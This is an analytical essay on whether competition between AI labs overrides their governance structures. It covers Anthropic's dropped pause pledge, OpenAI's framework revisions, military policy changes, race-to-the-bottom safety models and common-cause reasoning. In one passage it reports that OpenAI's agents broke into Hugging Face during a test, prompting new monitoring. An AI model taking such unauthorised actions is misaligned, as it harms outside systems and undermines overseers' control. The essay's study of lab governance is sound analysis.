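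None of the three labs blamed a rival. Haste, understaffed safety teams or indifference would each explain the gaps. The pattern also doesn't follow legal form, since one of the three labs was under a nonprofit. Anthropic published a system card with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on launch day that February, but OpenAI also released system cards at launch for many of its models, so this is weak evidence for crediting Anthropic's Trust.

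### Changes in the other direction

With the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic loosened a security rule, as described above, but also switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. These include classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with weapons. Anthropic says its policy forced it to develop these, and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. A count of policy edits would include the narrower security standard but not the new safeguards, because applying an existing rule for the first time doesn't change the policy's text.

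OpenAI's 2026 record has the same feature. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a heavy burden for a company short of computing power and money. OpenAI accepted that burden after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. This embarrassing accident seems a likelier cause of the new monitoring than either rivals or the nonprofit.

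OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Two documents it has published since then are separate from that rewrite. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The Model Spec describes how models should behave and does not specify which capabilities require which safeguards. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for standards that all labs would share. There is a dispute over who inside OpenAI applies the existing framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

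Anthropic's new reporting duties are real but weaker than the pledge they accompanied. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and grade itself against a public roadmap of goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company declared one goal met on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The goal was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters, by 1 January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme (which pays people who find such flaws) combined. Anyone comparing only the two versions of the roadmap would see a safety goal disappear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October roadmap also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

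The Midas Project keeps the best-known running tally of such changes. It monitors companies' public policy pages and logs the edits it considers meaningful. By mid-2025 it had recorded about 30 significant edits since 2023, according to Quartz. The log is valuable because it includes edits that nobody announced. But the project's staff decide what is significant, and they are looking for companies backing away from commitments, so the log can't be used to estimate how often commitments fail. Zhu's study is the better source for proportions. Quartz's examples also include OpenAI replacing "impact-driven" with "AGI focus" in a list of values for employees, a revealing edit even though "impact-driven" was never a safeguard.

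### Whether a lone pledge is worth keeping

Critics say that a promise a company can drop because of competition was never a constraint. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay by an engineer who had recommended Anthropic to others, compares the policy's history with the company's value. Anthropic made the pledge when it was worth around $4 billion, still had it in September 2025 at $183 billion, and had dropped it by the month it raised money at $380 billion. The essay does not claim that one caused the other, which would be hard to show because Anthropic's value was rising so fast that almost any decision would have coincided with a record. Its better argument concerns Anthropic's June 2026 offer to slow down if every other frontier lab verifiably did the same. The essay argues that Anthropic will never have to slow down because one of those labs never will.

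Anthropic replies that pausing alone makes things worse, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says the careful lab would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. The essay accepts this argument and describes its soundness as the most worrying part.

The logic holds only if Anthropic is safer than the labs it would leave in front and its own progress does not push them to go faster, and Anthropic cannot simply assume either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that leading accelerates the field. But he believes in a "Race to the Top", in which a lab's good practices spread because recruits and customers ask rivals for them, and says this works best for the leading company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the case for racing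 to be first is weaker if the method still works from second place, as Amodei admits it does. Mowshowitz also thinks the "top" is far too low.

Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for conditional pledges than bad faith. One of Anthropic's duties to delay applies only if it has strong evidence about its competitors' protections, and Anthropic warns in its policy that in many cases it will not know enough to tell. OpenAI similarly says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. So even if every lab were careful, such a pledge could remain inactive because none could prove it to the others. Both companies now want common rules to solve this. OpenAI proposes that labs show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, so that cautious labs are not at a disadvantage, and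 Amodei proposes legislation.

One event since then counts against the critics' prediction that commitments always lose to competition. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. It made this promise alone, alongside costly delays to its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company's shares rose on the news, though it was also facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Two weeks is short compared with an open-ended pause, but the promise shows that a company can make some unilateral commitments under competition.

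### Who had to approve

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust therefore had a right to be heard on version 3.0 but could not veto it, and its appointees were not yet a majority of the board in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement does not mention how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

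The board's approval rules out the crudest form of override, in which managers drop a safeguard without the directors' knowledge. But the directors themselves may have given up the pledge because of rivals when they would have kept it with less competition, which would also be *competitive override*. Kaplan's words are good evidence that rivals were a reason, which meets half of the definition. The other half requires that the structure would otherwise have preserved the pledge, and the evidence for this is poor. A director bound to the responsible development of AI could sincerely accept the collective action argument, and Anthropic's leaders had reserved the right to act on it since 2023. Agreement looks more likely than override, but the entry should stay "unclear". Board minutes or a trustee's objection could change it.

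The same revision gave the Trust a new veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report themselves and then inform the board and the Trust. If they want to go ahead largely because other labs' models are just as dangerous, which is the argument Anthropic had used to remove the pledge, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Version 3.2 added the Trust's power over outside reviewers two weeks after Anthropic announced that Trust appointees held a board majority. The timing may be a coincidence, and outsiders couldn't distinguish a veto that trustees never use from one they don't have. On paper, though, the Trust's role grew while Anthropic's duty to pause shrank, which fits poorly with the *no effect* version.

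At OpenAI, management decides which safeguards are sufficient on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. The April 2025 competitor clause stayed in force, so the board evidently did not object enough to remove it. Google and Meta have no comparable mission-based body. Rost compares six arrangements and considers voluntary lab commitments the weakest in institutional design, even though they are the ones that govern the most capable systems.

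## Tracing how competition could override a legal form

Jared Kaplan gave a motive for ending Anthropic's pledge to pause when he blamed competitors. Showing that competition overrode the company's structure would also require evidence of how pressure from rivals reached the directors or trustees who could have kept the pledge. That pressure could have reached them by at least six routes, each of which would leave different evidence.

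| Route | Steps | Evidence that would show it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and computing power | A frontier model costs more than the lab earns; funders and suppliers favour labs that hold nothing back; the lab drops a restraint to keep them | A funding or supply deal that depends on dropping the restraint |
| Customers | A rival offers a more capable or less restricted product; customers leave; the lab matches it | Lost sales that customers blame on the restraint, followed by its removal |
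| Staff | Researchers prefer the lab with the best models or the most valuable shares; they threaten to leave; managers give way | Resignations over the restraint, and a change made to stop them |
| A less careful rival | Leaders expect a careless rival to lead; they decide it is safer to lead themselves; they cut precautions to do so | Internal papers comparing the rival's safeguards with the lab's own |
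| Survival | Labs that hold back run short of money and fall behind; only profit-seekers remain | Restrained labs dropping out of the frontier, without any lab changing its mind |
| Change of structure | Leaders need money or freedom; they rewrite the legal form; the new form permits what the old one forbade | An investor's demand for the change, then conduct that the old form barred |

### Money and computing power

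Anthropic is the easiest lab to check because, before listing, it had to tell investors what could hurt the company. Its computing and infrastructure commitments are about eleven times its annualized revenue, which was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that, under two contracts, Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with its rival SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) over terms running into 2029.

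Most of these costs are fixed, while Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. A lab that holds back a finished model for six months still has to pay for the chips, and that can affect its decision even if no investor complains.

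Suppliers also have influence. Anthropic gets computing infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and it warns that the big cloud companies could favour their own AI models in pricing, placement or access to computing. Google and Amazon are its shareholders and resellers as well as its suppliers.

But a lab can depend on suppliers and funders without giving up a safeguard to satisfy them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion before it listed, well above the payments due within twelve months. The listing and private share sales to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia added more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). With that much cash, Anthropic could for some time refuse a funder's demand.

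*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues, more pessimistically, that investors have bet on speed and will not let the companies slow down, since nobody can take back what has already been built. Anthropic's shares rose in November 2026 on the news that it was delaying its next model, which counts somewhat against this view.

### Customers and staff

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A lab that skipped a release might therefore lose a lot of business quickly. The figure probably overstates the danger, since many of those customers would have kept using an older Claude without a new one. Still, the company warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals.

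Rivals seem to affect Anthropic's prices. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. No charter forbids a discount, though, so this is ordinary competition. If Anthropic had weakened a safeguard to win back the same customers, that would be evidence of override.

Refusing one buyer can also reduce sales to others. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

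Staff pressure has defeated a board at least once, at OpenAI in November 2023. Anthropic also names the loss of key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But not all researchers want their employer to go faster. Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI over safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger stayed, though he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A lab that hurried to keep its staff could lose people like these, so a resignation supports the competition explanation only if the person left because the lab was holding back.

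### Fear of a less careful rival

Leaders can also persuade themselves to abandon a restraint without any threat from investors, customers or staff. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a race leads teams to cut safety precautions.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

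A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

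- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs ε more risk. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = μ/(e·n), or at complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e·n). Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

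| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More rivals and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here. Less obviously, ignorance is the safest condition, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has reason to take risks. Frontier labs publish test scores with many of their releases, so the last column is probably closest to their situation.

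Governance structure could enter this model through e, which measures how much a lab minds a rival winning. A lab whose purpose is to benefit humanity should care little about who builds safe AI. OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence amounts to setting e near zero late in the race. On this reading, a mission that directors took seriously would make the race safer.

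The same mission can have the opposite effect if we drop the assumption that all teams are alike. Suppose a lab with no enmity expects a careless rival to win with a safety level of 0.5, and can win only by cutting its own safety from 0.9 to 0.6. It should make the cut, because the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 40%. If the rival then cut its safety to 0.4 and pulled ahead again, the lab would accept any safety level above 0.4 to win. Armstrong and colleagues call this step-by-step decline a ratchet.

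This is close to Anthropic's own argument against pausing alone, and greed plays no part in it.

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody has measured μ or e. The model also assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, whereas real labs release one system after another and can learn from accidents. A reader quoted in *AI arms race*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. That is true of reliability, but less so of safeguards against misuse, since a system can work well and still help someone build a weapon.

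Lab leaders almost certainly have this fear or something like it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the leaders' claim that none of them can slow down alone, and add that each lab, acting in good faith, ends up moving faster than any of them thinks wise. It is harder to show that the fear has overridden a corporate structure. That would require knowing that the directors would have refused if not for the fear, and at Anthropic several of the people with power over the decision share it.

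### Whether only profit-seekers can survive

*Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the broadest case against corporate structure. It argues from four premises that only companies that maximize profit can stay at the frontier, whatever their legal form.

*A lab has to stay at the frontier.* According to the post, this applies even to a lab founded for safety, because it otherwise couldn't study the most advanced models, attract the best researchers or justify its spending on computing. This is debatable for safety research. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones, and researchers can learn a good deal from a four-month-old model. The premise is stronger for a company that has to sell its models to pay for them.

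*Only profit-driven funders can pay for it.* The profit-driven funders in the post are mainly large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors. The claim has proved largely right, since the money behind OpenAI and Anthropic came mostly from such companies and, in Anthropic's case, later from the stock market.

*These funders will back only a lab that looks fully committed to profit.* According to the post, it would be imprudent for Microsoft to spend billions on a model it expected to stay unreleased for altruistic reasons, and doing so might breach its duty to its shareholders. A reader who worked for a group promoting self-governance by AI companies replied that funders had already contradicted this premise by backing OpenAI when it capped investors' returns and Anthropic as a public benefit corporation.

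Anthropic's listing was a second test of this premise. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. In November the shares sold above their target range of $70 to $78, and investors reportedly ordered several times the number on offer. The shares may still have sold at a discount, but nobody knows what they would have fetched if Anthropic had no mission. Mowshowitz also thinks that, in the prospectus, the company played down its willingness to pay for safety and tried to sound like a normal business. Managers who believed the premise would behave this way.

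*A lab that resists will lose its computing and its researchers to one that does not.* The reader doubted that competition is so severe. Large companies with secure positions often forgo some profit, and the reader expected Apple to pursue carbon neutrality without losing its lead in electronics. Accidents are also bad for business, so safety is sometimes profitable, as the post accepts. Finally, the reader argued that many people at the leading labs sincerely worry about AI, and that this would restrain all of those labs. This seems too hopeful, because a single rival that worries less could take their customers.

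The post's conclusion is that mission-based structures exist only because they have not yet interfered with profits. No surviving structure could count against this conclusion, however long it lasted, which is a problem the post's premises do not have.

Some of the argument's implications can be checked, however. The post suggested that OpenAI might drop the rest of its safety-focused structure on the way to a stock market listing, but the nonprofit kept control in 2025 after two attorneys general intervened. The argument also implies that labs with a mission-based body should have fallen behind by now, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not.

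Defenders can answer that the real test is still to come. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually*, another forum post, argues that generous investors have let labs keep ideals that may not survive the need to make money. It also argues that the labs can raise only about one more round of capital before they must become profitable. Anthropic may already be profitable. WGCU reports adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, against a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. Profit makes a lab less dependent on funders, but we can't tell from the profit alone what the lab gave up to earn it.

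The reader's more modest conclusion fits this record better: frontier labs generally seek profit, though imperfectly, and profit does not always conflict with safety.

### When competition changes the structure itself

A lab that finds its legal form inconvenient may change the form instead of breaking its rules. OpenAI is the best-documented example of any of the six routes, because its leaders said openly that they needed a different structure to raise more money. The company got part of what it wanted. Rivals' spending largely determines how much capital a lab needs, but competition is not the only reason for that need, since frontier models would be expensive even for a lab without rivals.

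An analyst filling in a comparison table could easily miss this route. xAI stopped being a benefit corporation in May 2024. If it had done something that June that its old status forbade, the column for conduct predicted from its structure would read "permitted", and the table would show no conflict. When a lab has converted, it is safer to fill in that column for both the old form and the new one.

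### A worked example

A small calculation shows how structure and competition can both matter. Suppose several labs are deciding whether to make the same move, such as lifting a ban on some use of their models. A lab moves if

b + c·p > m·h

Here b is what the lab gains from the move regardless of what its rivals do, c is what it loses by abstaining once all its rivals have moved, and p is the share of rivals that have moved so far. The harm to the mission is h, and m is the weight the lab's governance structure gives to that harm.

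Let b = 1.2, c = 4 and h = 2. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Weight m | Harm as the lab counts it, m·h | When the lab moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | At once, because the gain of 1.2 is already larger |
| 1 | 2 | When more than 0.2 of its rivals have moved |
| 2 | 4 | When more than 0.7 of its rivals have moved |

Now take four labs, each with three rivals, and let them respond to one another in turn.

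| Round | Weights 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 | Weights 0.5, 1, 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 0.5 lab moves | The 0.5 lab moves |
| 2 | Both labs of weight 1 see a third of their rivals moved, and follow | The lab of weight 1 sees a third of its rivals moved, and follows |
| 3 | The lab of weight 2 sees all its rivals moved, and follows | Each lab of weight 2 sees two-thirds of its rivals moved, about 0.67, and holds out |

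The two groups face equally strong competition but differ in one lab's structure. In the first group, every lab eventually moves, so an observer might conclude that structure has no effect. In the second group, half the labs do not move.

The two holdouts also keep each other from moving. If one moved for an unrelated reason, such as a new chief executive, the other would see that all its rivals had moved and would follow. If the lab of weight 0.5 had a weight of 1 instead, no lab in either group would move.

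A small change would end the second group's restraint. For each holdout, the left side of the formula is 1.2 + 4 × 2/3, or about 3.87, just short of the 4 needed. If the penalty for abstaining rose from 4 to anything above 4.2, both holdouts would stop abstaining.

A small fall in h would do the same. This matters because labs often argue that their own restraint achieves less once rivals have moved, and OpenAI's competitor clause rests on that argument. If h fell from 2 to 1.9 for this reason, both holdouts would move even though their structure and the cost of abstaining had not changed. That would be hard to call an override, since the directors would still be giving the mission its full weight.

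For a real lab, m has to come from its governing documents, in particular from who can stop a decision and whether they have ever done so. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking of any lab whether its power to stop would hold if competitors continued. If m is instead inferred from what the lab did, the formula fits every case.

### What the routes predict

If competition overrides structure in this way, labs with stronger structures should move later. The *no effect* version of the claim means that m is the same for every lab, so it predicts no such order. The military policy changes of 2024 and 2025 came in roughly the reverse order, with OpenAI first and Google last.

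A restrained lab should also move after its rivals do. This order alone is weak evidence, since labs may copy one another without pressure, and a lab that expects its rivals to move may go first. It is better evidence if a lab turned down a step, saw its rivals take it, and then took it too.

If competition drove a change, we would expect the lab to mention rivals when explaining it, and to do so more plainly to its own board than in its blog posts. By this test, Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause fits the competition explanation much better than the military changes do, because Kaplan spoke of competing developers, while the labs that changed their military rules mostly spoke of China or of serving democracies.

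If rivals' moves cause a lab to drop a restraint, the lab should be more willing to restore it once those rivals reverse course. If the lab still does not restore it, it probably dropped the restraint for another reason or has come to depend on the business it gained.

### How far control by founders and a trust protects Anthropic

Investors cannot use votes to override Anthropic's legal form, because outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Alphabet and Amazon hold non-voting stakes, which were worth about $149 billion and $159 billion at the offer price, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that even if someone who did not share the company's mission obtained the Trust's special share, directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose.

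This removes one part of c in the formula. A director who votes to delay a model doesn't have to fear that shareholders will vote in a replacement. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' stock. The founders, whose votes insulate Anthropic from investors, are large shareholders themselves and would also lose a lot if the price fell. Dario Amodei's 1.3% of the company was worth $19.8 billion at the offer price.

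The other parts of c do not change. Amazon cannot vote against a cautious board, but it could promote its own models ahead of Claude. Customers can still switch to a rival, and researchers can still resign, no matter who elects the directors.

Fear of a careless rival may even have more influence under this arrangement. The founders themselves argue that a careful lab should not pause alone, and their votes prevent outside shareholders from making them reconsider. Resistance would have to come mainly from the directors the Trust appoints, but founders and employees together may be able to overrule the Trust.

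## Checking for common causes

A lab can act soon after another without responding to it. Before attributing similar actions to competition, an analyst needs to check what else might have influenced all the labs at about the same time.

### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this question precise in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose two events happen together more often than chance would predict, and neither causes the other. According to his common-cause principle, an earlier event causes both, and the correlation disappears once we hold that event fixed. Reichenbach called this "screening off".

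Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to it. The leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, which serves tainted food on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill 80% of the time after eating tainted food and 10% of the time otherwise.

- Each actor is ill on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17% of nights.
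- If the illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on 0.17², or about 2.9%, of nights.
- Both are actually ill on 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 7.3% of nights.

If a theater's two leads share a meal that has a 10% chance of being bad, each has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is bad and a 10% chance if it is good, whether or not the other is ill. An understudy who hears that the leading man is ill should raise her estimate that the leading lady is ill too from 17% to 43% (0.073/0.17). The shared meal explains the whole increase, though the understudy might conclude that he infected her. For AI labs, infection corresponds to rivalry, and the food to something like a new government budget.

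The principle is about patterns, so it does not show what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%, so on about one such night in eight the food was fine. Two labs' announcements in the same week are also a single case, so the principle does not show whether they had a common cause.

There may also be more than one shared cause. Suppose flu is going round on 20% of the nights with good food, and each actor is ill on 30% of the flu nights and 5% of the others. Each is still ill on 10% of the nights with good food, but both are now ill on 2% of those nights instead of 1%. Someone who had checked only the food would wrongly take the remaining correlation for infection. Similarly, ruling out one shared cause of the labs' conduct does not show that competition explains it.

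A correlation can also vanish when the factor held fixed lies between the two events. This is one reason screening off does not prove a common cause, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns against thinking it does. Suppose a rival's launch alarms a lab's investors, who press the lab to launch its own product. Holding the investors' alarm fixed would remove the correlation between the launches, even though the first launch caused the second. Only conditions that came before both actions belong on the list of common causes.

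Finally, things that grow over time will seem related whatever their causes. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. The labs' revenue, computing power and defence work all grew after 2023, so a chart showing any two rising together would be weak evidence of a link between them. The dates of particular decisions are more useful.

Five labs are too few to estimate probabilities like those in the theatre troupe example. An analyst can still check whether a proposed common cause came early enough to explain the labs' conduct, and whether labs it did not reach acted the same way.

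### Seven shared causes

| Shared cause | Looser military rules, new contracts | Reasoning models and agents | Looser safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technical advance all could copy | No | Yes | Slightly |
| Government demand and money | Yes, especially the July 2025 contracts | No | No |
| The 2024 election and January 2025 policies | Google's change and later contracts | No | Possibly, from February 2025 |
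| Concern about China | Yes | Perhaps their pace | Perhaps |
| Shared investors, suppliers and staff | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Founders' beliefs | Only if the beliefs changed | Yes | Partly |
| Regulation that applies to all | No | No | Explains publishing, not loosening |

The labs may have built reasoning models because of a shared technical advance. OpenAI's o1-preview gave the other labs a method to copy, but it was also a rival's product launch, so they could have been responding to the information, the threat, or both. If a university with nothing to sell had published the same result, the other labs would almost certainly still have built reasoning models, because the method improved their results, though they might have taken longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with a different owner and home market, took the same step, which supports the technical explanation. Meta had access to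 the same public information and was slower, so the advance does not explain the timing.

**Government demand and money.** Hays reports a Fortune analysis that found the Pentagon had paid AI companies close to $1 billion under official contracts in the two years to late 2024. The recipients Hays names are contractors such as Morsecorp, which works on autonomous vehicles, not frontier labs. Much of the military's generative AI work at that time consisted of small projects and tests, so the labs were mostly responding to money they expected. Erica Brescia, an investor, told Hays that defence contracts are hard to win but can pay for years. That gives a lab a reason to change its policy well before its first large contract.

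The Pentagon's growing interest in buying AI is a better candidate for a common cause than the size of the defence budget. Quartz connects the labs' change of position to President Trump's proposed $1 trillion budget, but Hays puts the 2024 budget at just below $1 trillion, so the increase was too small to explain a sudden change.

A former Pentagon official told Hays that some companies try to stay out of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in an attack, but their concerns sometimes fade once millions or billions of dollars are available, because "once you get in, you want to expand". If a mission-based lab gave up a restraint for that money, money would have overridden its structure. This would not be *competitive override*, since a lab with no rivals could do the same.

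**The election and the new administration.** Trump won on 5 November 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their military rules months earlier, and Meta announced its exception the day before the vote. The result cannot have caused these changes, although Meta may have considered the possible outcomes. Quartz's account, that companies abandoned their policies after the election, fits Google much better.

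Even for Google the cause is hard to isolate. On 20 January 2025 Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. DeepSeek released R1 on the same day. Google withdrew its weapons pledge 15 days later. A friendlier government, lighter federal oversight and alarm about a Chinese competitor could each explain a change at about that time, and the date alone is not enough to tell which of them influenced Google.

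**Investors, suppliers and staff.** Microsoft, Amazon and Google's own cloud business had defence customers, which could have led three labs towards military work without any of them watching the others. This does not explain Meta's military work, because Meta had no cloud business to protect. Staff protest weakened at several companies at once, which removed an obstacle to military work but did not give the companies a motive for it.

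**Founders' beliefs.** OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have connected founders. Altman and Musk both helped found OpenAI, Musk later founded xAI, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. A shared belief that powerful AI is coming, and that it matters who builds it, could explain why all three labs wanted to build reasoning models and agents. But unchanged beliefs cannot explain a reversal on defence work. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use the start-up's technology for military purposes, according to Hays, and Altman once said there were things he would "never do with the Department of Defense". To attribute the reversal to founders' beliefs, an analyst would have to show that those beliefs changed and find out why.

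**Regulation.** California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A law like this explains why different companies publish similar documents, but it is less clear why it would lead them to weaken their commitments. Companies might promise less if they are liable for breaking their own frameworks. That might have influenced revisions in 2026, but Google and OpenAI added their competitor clauses in the first half of 2025, before the law existed.

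### Rivalry with China

Concern about China is the hardest candidate to classify, because the word "competition" covers at least three situations.

Suppose a lab's leaders fear that an authoritarian state will use AI to dominate other countries, and would want to help the US military even if every other American lab refused. That fear is a *common cause* of similar conduct among American labs. Suppose instead that customers are leaving for DeepSeek's cheaper models, and the lab drops a safeguard to win them back. DeepSeek is then a commercial rival like any other, and its nationality makes no difference. The two situations can also combine, as when fear of China leads the US government to spend more and American labs compete for the money. The fear is a common cause of their interest in defence work, while the contest for contracts may affect how quickly they move and what terms they accept.

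A useful test is whether the lab would still have acted if the other American labs had all agreed to hold back. If so, concern about China counts as a common cause; otherwise, competition between labs explains the action. Counting rivalry between countries as competition between labs would make the claim that competition overrides corporate structure much easier to confirm but much less interesting, since almost any defence contract would support it.

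Anthropic's conduct is some evidence that concern about China can be separate from commercial rivalry. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A lab that cared only about matching its rivals' sales would have kept those customers. The decision may also have earned goodwill in Washington, so it doesn't prove that the concern was sincere.

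A common cause should come from outside the labs, but their leaders have helped to encourage Washington's demand for military AI. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a strategy towards China that Amodei and RAND call the "entente", and that was gaining support in national security, AI safety and technology circles. Tegmark thinks the strategy is fundamentally flawed and would harm American security. If he is right about who promotes it, Washington's demand is partly a response to arguments that AI companies made. The government's budget would still be a shared cause of the contracts, but not an entirely independent one.

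### Imitation

Organizations sometimes become alike without a shared shock or losing business to one another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) called the process of becoming alike isomorphism, and argued that the pressure behind it had moved from the competitive marketplace to the state and the professions. A forum post about the article, *We ask...why there is such startling homogeneity of organizational forms and practices*, quotes their definitions of three kinds of isomorphism.

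*Coercive* isomorphism comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes one of the cases behind the theory, that of WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding WNET depended on, and the station felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. The equivalent for AI labs is the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Such pressure makes labs more alike only if they give in, and Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, as *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed.

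*Mimetic* isomorphism is copying under uncertainty, and the early safety frameworks are a plausible example. OpenAI and Google published theirs within nine months of Anthropic's. Nobody could reliably measure the dangers, and a lab without a framework was not obviously losing customers, so following a respected example was a natural choice. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes DiMaggio and Powell's view that common structures owe more to copying than to evidence that they work better. But Google published its framework in the same month as the Seoul pledge, so government pressure may explain it as well as copying does.

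*Normative* isomorphism spreads through professions, whose members share training, employers and an idea of how a serious organization behaves. In 1979 Powell watched colourfully dressed Yale students change into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms. Researchers who move between labs can carry habits with them, and so can executives. In 2025, according to Quartz, the US Army created a reserve unit whose first officers included Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, and OpenAI's Kevin Weil. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising on AI and helping to recruit specialists, though not on projects involving their own employers. People who advise the same army may come to share a view of what a responsible company should sell it. But the unit was created after the labs had loosened their rules, so it could explain only later similarities.

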